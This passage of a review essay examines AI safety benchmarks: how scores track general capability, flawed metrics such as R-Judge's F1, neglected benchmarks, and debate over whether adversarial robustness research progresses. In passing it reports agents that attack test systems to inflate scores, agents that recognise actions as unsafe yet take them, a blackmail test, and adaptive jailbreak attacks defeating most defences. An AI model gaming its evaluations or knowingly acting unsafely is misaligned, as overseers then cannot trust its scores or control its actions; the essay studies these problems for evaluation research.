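Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to ability, and it was hard to predict which ones. AdvGLUE, for example, tests robustness by adding typos and other disruptions to ordinary language tasks. Its correlation with ability was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the original tasks, so the disruptions had barely changed what it measured.

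Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, shows how ability can enter a safety score through the formula. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model states confidence c on a set of questions and gets a share a of them right, its average squared error is

> (a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The first term of the Brier score measures calibration, and the second depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time but claims 80% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, which is worse. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first term alone.

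### Why a correlated score can still record progress

An improvement on a safety benchmark can be real even when scores correlate highly with general ability. If more capable models repeat fewer myths, their users read fewer, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that a desirable property that rises with ability will probably keep improving as models do. They object to developers taking credit for that improvement as safety work, and they advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that greater ability won't fix.

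The correlation also depends only on the order of the models. If a new training method raised every model's TruthfulQA score by ten points, the correlation would stay the same even though every model had improved. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

With only 26 models, the figures are also imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 81.2% for TruthfulQA is compatible with a true value from about 60% to 92%, and the −28.4% for GCG with one from about −62% to 14%. These ranges are too narrow if models from the same developer resemble one another. The TruthfulQA figure is still clearly positive, but it is unclear whether more capable models resist GCG better or worse.

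### One label, several rankings

Two tests of the same property should rank models in roughly the same order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concerned safety. They grouped the safety benchmarks under seven concepts, such as bias and refusal, and found that benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly.

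Weak agreement between two benchmarks doesn't prove that either is badly made, because they may cover different and equally legitimate parts of a broad concept. It is a stronger warning sign when a benchmark agrees better with tests of something else. BBQ tests bias with questions about social groups, but ranking models by their accuracy on it gave results closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that this accuracy score is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Ren's team had found the same problem in the half of BBQ where the text makes the right answer clear. BBQ's designers included that half as a comparison, not as a measure of bias.

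Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model finds):

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

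About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested had a lower F1, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Another of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of 18 models on it. On R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it is a weak agent, since the score doesn't separate refusing a task from failing at it. R-Judge also tests whether a model recognises danger, while AgentHarm tests whether it acts safely. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in several benchmarks, agents recognised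 an action as unsafe and took it anyway.

### What 210 benchmarks leave out

The review by Yu and colleagues classified 210 safety benchmarks by the risks they cover. Of these, 170 test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already expect, and only two look for harms that nobody has anticipated.

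Of the benchmarks, 89% used fixed data and 68% tested only a single exchange with the model. Pass-or-fail rates were the only or main result in 79% of them. Thirty-six benchmarks distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indications of trends rather than exact measurements.

A pass rate also doesn't measure how often a situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 4.9% of hateful requests and 15.2% of sexual ones. In a collection of real conversations, 0.14% of requests were hateful and 5.93% were sexual. Per 100,000 requests, the model would therefore fail to refuse about 7 hateful ones and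 900 sexual ones, so a threefold difference on the benchmark becomes more than a hundredfold. (The paper's table gives 120 instead of 900, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The estimate assumes that the benchmark's requests resemble those of real users.

### Benchmarks that nobody maintains

Some of these gaps persist because few people have a reason to close them. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. The other four hadn't changed theirs since publication and had no plans to.

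The one developer who updated his benchmark believed that a test question is valid only until someone shares it, because AI companies then collect it as training data. He estimated an "expiration date" for each set of questions he published. Three of the five developers named saturation as a common reason for abandoning a benchmark. The interviewers tried to keep the conversation on how the meaning of harm changes over time, but the developers kept returning to leaked questions and saturated scores.

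Developers neglected their benchmarks partly because they lacked money and time. One had intended to maintain his benchmark but gave up because he never learned whether anyone used it. Developers in industry evaluated their own companies' systems with internal tests instead of published benchmarks. They based these tests on user logs, user feedback and simulated attacks, and changed them constantly.

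Five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts, can't represent the field, but their accounts suggest why a flawed benchmark can stay in use for years. The accounts also mean that readers may learn little from the published scores about how companies decide whether a system is safe to release.

### The argument that the field is not progressing

The most pessimistic reading of this record comes from people who have spent years testing defences. Rando and colleagues, whose position paper appeared at ICML 2026, gave it the title "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on AI models and defences against them. The argument has four premises:

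1. After a decade of work, even robustness to small image changes, a simple and precisely defined problem, remains largely unsolved.
2. The corresponding problems for language models are harder to define.
3. They are harder to solve.
4. They are harder to evaluate.

Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of such work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

The second premise rests partly on the lack of a natural limit on which prompts count as attacks. An altered photograph of a cat is a meaningful attack only if it still shows a cat, but any prompt that draws out harmful text could count. Some attacks therefore succeed trivially, as when a user pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, which exposes no real weakness.

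Unlearning has similarly lost a clear definition. It originally meant making a model indistinguishable from one trained without a particular example, and there are exact methods for doing this. The term is now also used for removing all knowledge of a subject such as biological weapons, but nobody can say exactly which documents contain that knowledge or where it ends and ordinary biology begins.

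On the third premise, Rando and colleagues point out that developers can't easily train a model against the worst attacks if only people can find them. This premise has weakened. In the later re-test of twelve language-model defences, adaptive attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against ten. Better automated attacks help testers and may eventually help developers train stronger models, but they aren't a defence by themselves.

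The fourth premise covers unreliable judges, commercial models that change without notice, and the cost of a fair comparison. To measure the effect of poisoned training data, for example, a researcher should train one model with the data and one without it, but a single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars.

These premises support a weaker conclusion than the paper's title states. Without a reliable measure of progress, nobody can show that there has been none. The paper's stated position, that progress is increasingly difficult to track, is more careful. Its more direct evidence is that most models still produce harmful text under attack.

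### The views that the paper answers

One of the four objections that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. On this view, researchers could have defined a toy problem for language models too, such as jailbreaks that may add only a prefix of fixed length, but they chose to study attackers without such limits.

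Rando and colleagues separate two reasons for doing the research. Work that exposes a real danger can be valuable without an exact definition of harm. Work meant to advance scientific understanding should choose a narrow problem that researchers can state formally, as they did with small image changes. If researchers can't solve the narrow problem, Rando and colleagues see little hope of solving the broader one.

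Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than image attacks. Rando and colleagues doubt this because the same knowledge can take so many forms. A third objection is that layered safeguards may be enough in practice. Rando and colleagues reply that secrecy about such safeguards prevents independent testing, and that keeping researchers out has led to serious breaches in other areas of security.

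The last objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. The paper's response is that the worst case has barely improved. Fewer successful attacks are a real gain if each one produces an insult, but a much smaller gain if a single success could help someone build a weapon.

### The case for measurable goals

The paper seems to have no published rebuttal, but other researchers have defended work towards measurable goals. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, share much of its diagnosis. They blame a decade of weak defences on researchers who pursued better scores without rigorous, standardised testing. To measure progress properly, they propose dividing the problem into parts that researchers can address separately, with results that others can reproduce and compare. Rando's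 team largely agrees with them on this.

Ren and colleagues set out verbal arguments for and against several areas of safety research and found that these were poor guides to which benchmarks correlated with ability. They want developers of new safety benchmarks to report this correlation and to design tests in which it is low. They also argue that empirical measurement should replace abstract theorising about alignment as a guide to research. Their data don't fully support this last claim, since a theory may concern dangers that no current benchmark covers.

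*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) treats faulty benchmarks as an engineering problem. It covers tests of how well agents find security flaws, in which an agent may attack the test instead of doing the task. The paper suggests hiding random strings in parts of the test system that an honest agent has no reason to read, and discarding the score if one appears in the agent's output. It also suggests paying for a deliberate attempt to cheat. If an agent with a $10,000 budget can't compromise the test, an ordinary high score is more likely to reflect ability.

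One recommendation for keeping tests current is to replace tasks regularly, as statisticians update the basket of goods in a consumer price index. In computer security, researchers kept using some intrusion-detection data sets for more than a decade instead of replacing them, although the data sets had become obsolete within two years. AI agents could write the new tasks, but a model that writes a test may share the blind spots of the model that takes it.

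The history of safety benchmarks gives this approach some support. Researchers found a flaw in TruthfulQA's answer options and published a corrected version, repaired AgentDojo's faulty tasks, and used AutoAttack to correct inflated robustness scores. They could do this because the original claims were public and precise enough to check.

Some models have also become harder to attack. The best-known disguises for harmful requests now almost never work on some leading models. If an attack's chance of success per try falls from 10% to 1%, the average number of tries before it works rises from 10 to 100. That may be enough to deter a curious user, but an automated attacker who pays a cent per try will spend, on average, a dollar instead of ten cents. Attack cost is therefore a useful measure only when it is reported with who the attacker is and what success is worth to them.

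A partial goal can also do harm when the test for it is weak. For example, k-Winners-Take-All seemed to improve on adversarial training but actually weakened it. A measurable goal is better than none only if someone keeps checking the measurement, and the interviews with benchmark developers suggest that this is uncommon.

### Whether safety is a well-specified problem

A broader inference from these failures is that safety isn't a well-specified optimisation problem. An optimisation problem is well specified if someone has stated what the developer may change, what to maximise and which limits apply, precisely enough that every possible solution has a definite value. It can be well specified even if nobody can compute that value or find a good solution.

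Yu and colleagues argue that nobody can fully specify safety requirements in advance, because people can't foresee every situation or decide in the abstract how to weigh competing values. They may be right, but some failed benchmarks support this claim better than others.

The image defences of 2018 and 2020 show that a well-specified problem can stay unsolved while people believe they have solved it. Robust accuracy under a fixed limit on pixel changes has an exact definition, and every classifier has a definite value. The developers had the right specification for their claim but tested it badly, and their attacks missed errors that existed. These cases are therefore no evidence that such failures come from poor specification.

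In other cases, the specification was precise but wrong. F1 on R-Judge is exactly defined, but a program that calls everything unsafe can beat real models on it. The limit on pixel changes was wrong for MNIST digits that a permitted change could turn into a different digit. Agent Security Bench counted the use of tools that it had forced on the agent. More testing against the same specification would not have helped, but someone who noticed the error could correct it.

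The definition of "harmful" output is an example of an incomplete specification. Developers can list clear cases, but they have no rule that settles every reply, and more effort may not produce one. A developer of a mental-health benchmark told Li and colleagues that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm, despite training sessions and several rounds of labelling. Another interviewee thought a benchmark should record such disagreement instead of forcing a single answer, since people in different parts of the world may consider different stereotypes harmful. When people disagree in this way, a single score to maximise reflects a choice about whose judgement counts.

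Some cases combine these faults. For WMDP, a score near 25% under ordinary questioning was the wrong target for a claim that the knowledge was gone. Accuracy after any permitted retraining is a better target, but testers can only approximate it, and the boundary of "hazardous knowledge" remains vague. In the blackmail test, it's clear what counts as blackmail, but nobody has specified the range of real situations the test should represent.

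Safety can't have an exact goal where people disagree about what is harmful or can't list the situations that matter, but some parts of it can. For example, a design like CaMeL can guarantee, under stated assumptions, that text an agent reads after making its plan can't add steps to that plan. This guarantee covers only a fraction of what "safe" means, but a developer can state it, test it and sometimes prove it.

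### The missing base rate

No study seems to have measured how often safety results fail, which is a separate question from why they fail. The published re-tests can't show what share of all safety results held up. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 safety results, and others re-test the 100 that look most doubtful. If 90 of those fail, the failure rate is 90% among the re-tests but could be anywhere from 9% to 99% among all 1,000, because the other 900 were not re-tested.

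Selection can make published defences look weaker or stronger than defences in general. Testers may choose defences they expect to break and leave out those they expect to hold, as the re-test of twelve language-model defences did with agents that plan before reading outside material. Failed attempts to break a defence also make less striking papers, so some may go unpublished. But developers rarely publish defences that failed their own tests, which keeps some weak defences out of the record.

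Small samples make it easy to find a pattern that isn't there. In the first seven models that Wang and colleagues compared, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between recognising harmless records and general knowledge also fell, from 0.85 in their first nine models to 0.16 with 20.

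Broader re-tests give a more mixed picture than the best-known failures. Athalye's team tested all nine eligible defences from one conference and broke seven at least partly. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of 13 of 49 models (about 27%) by more than ten percentage points. Neither figure shows how often safety results fail in general. The first covers a single conference. The second comes from running a standard attack, which can miss weaknesses, on a set of models that included many with adversarial training. For a better estimate, researchers would need to choose claims by a fixed rule before knowing which were weak, spend similar effort on each, and publish the results even for claims that held up.
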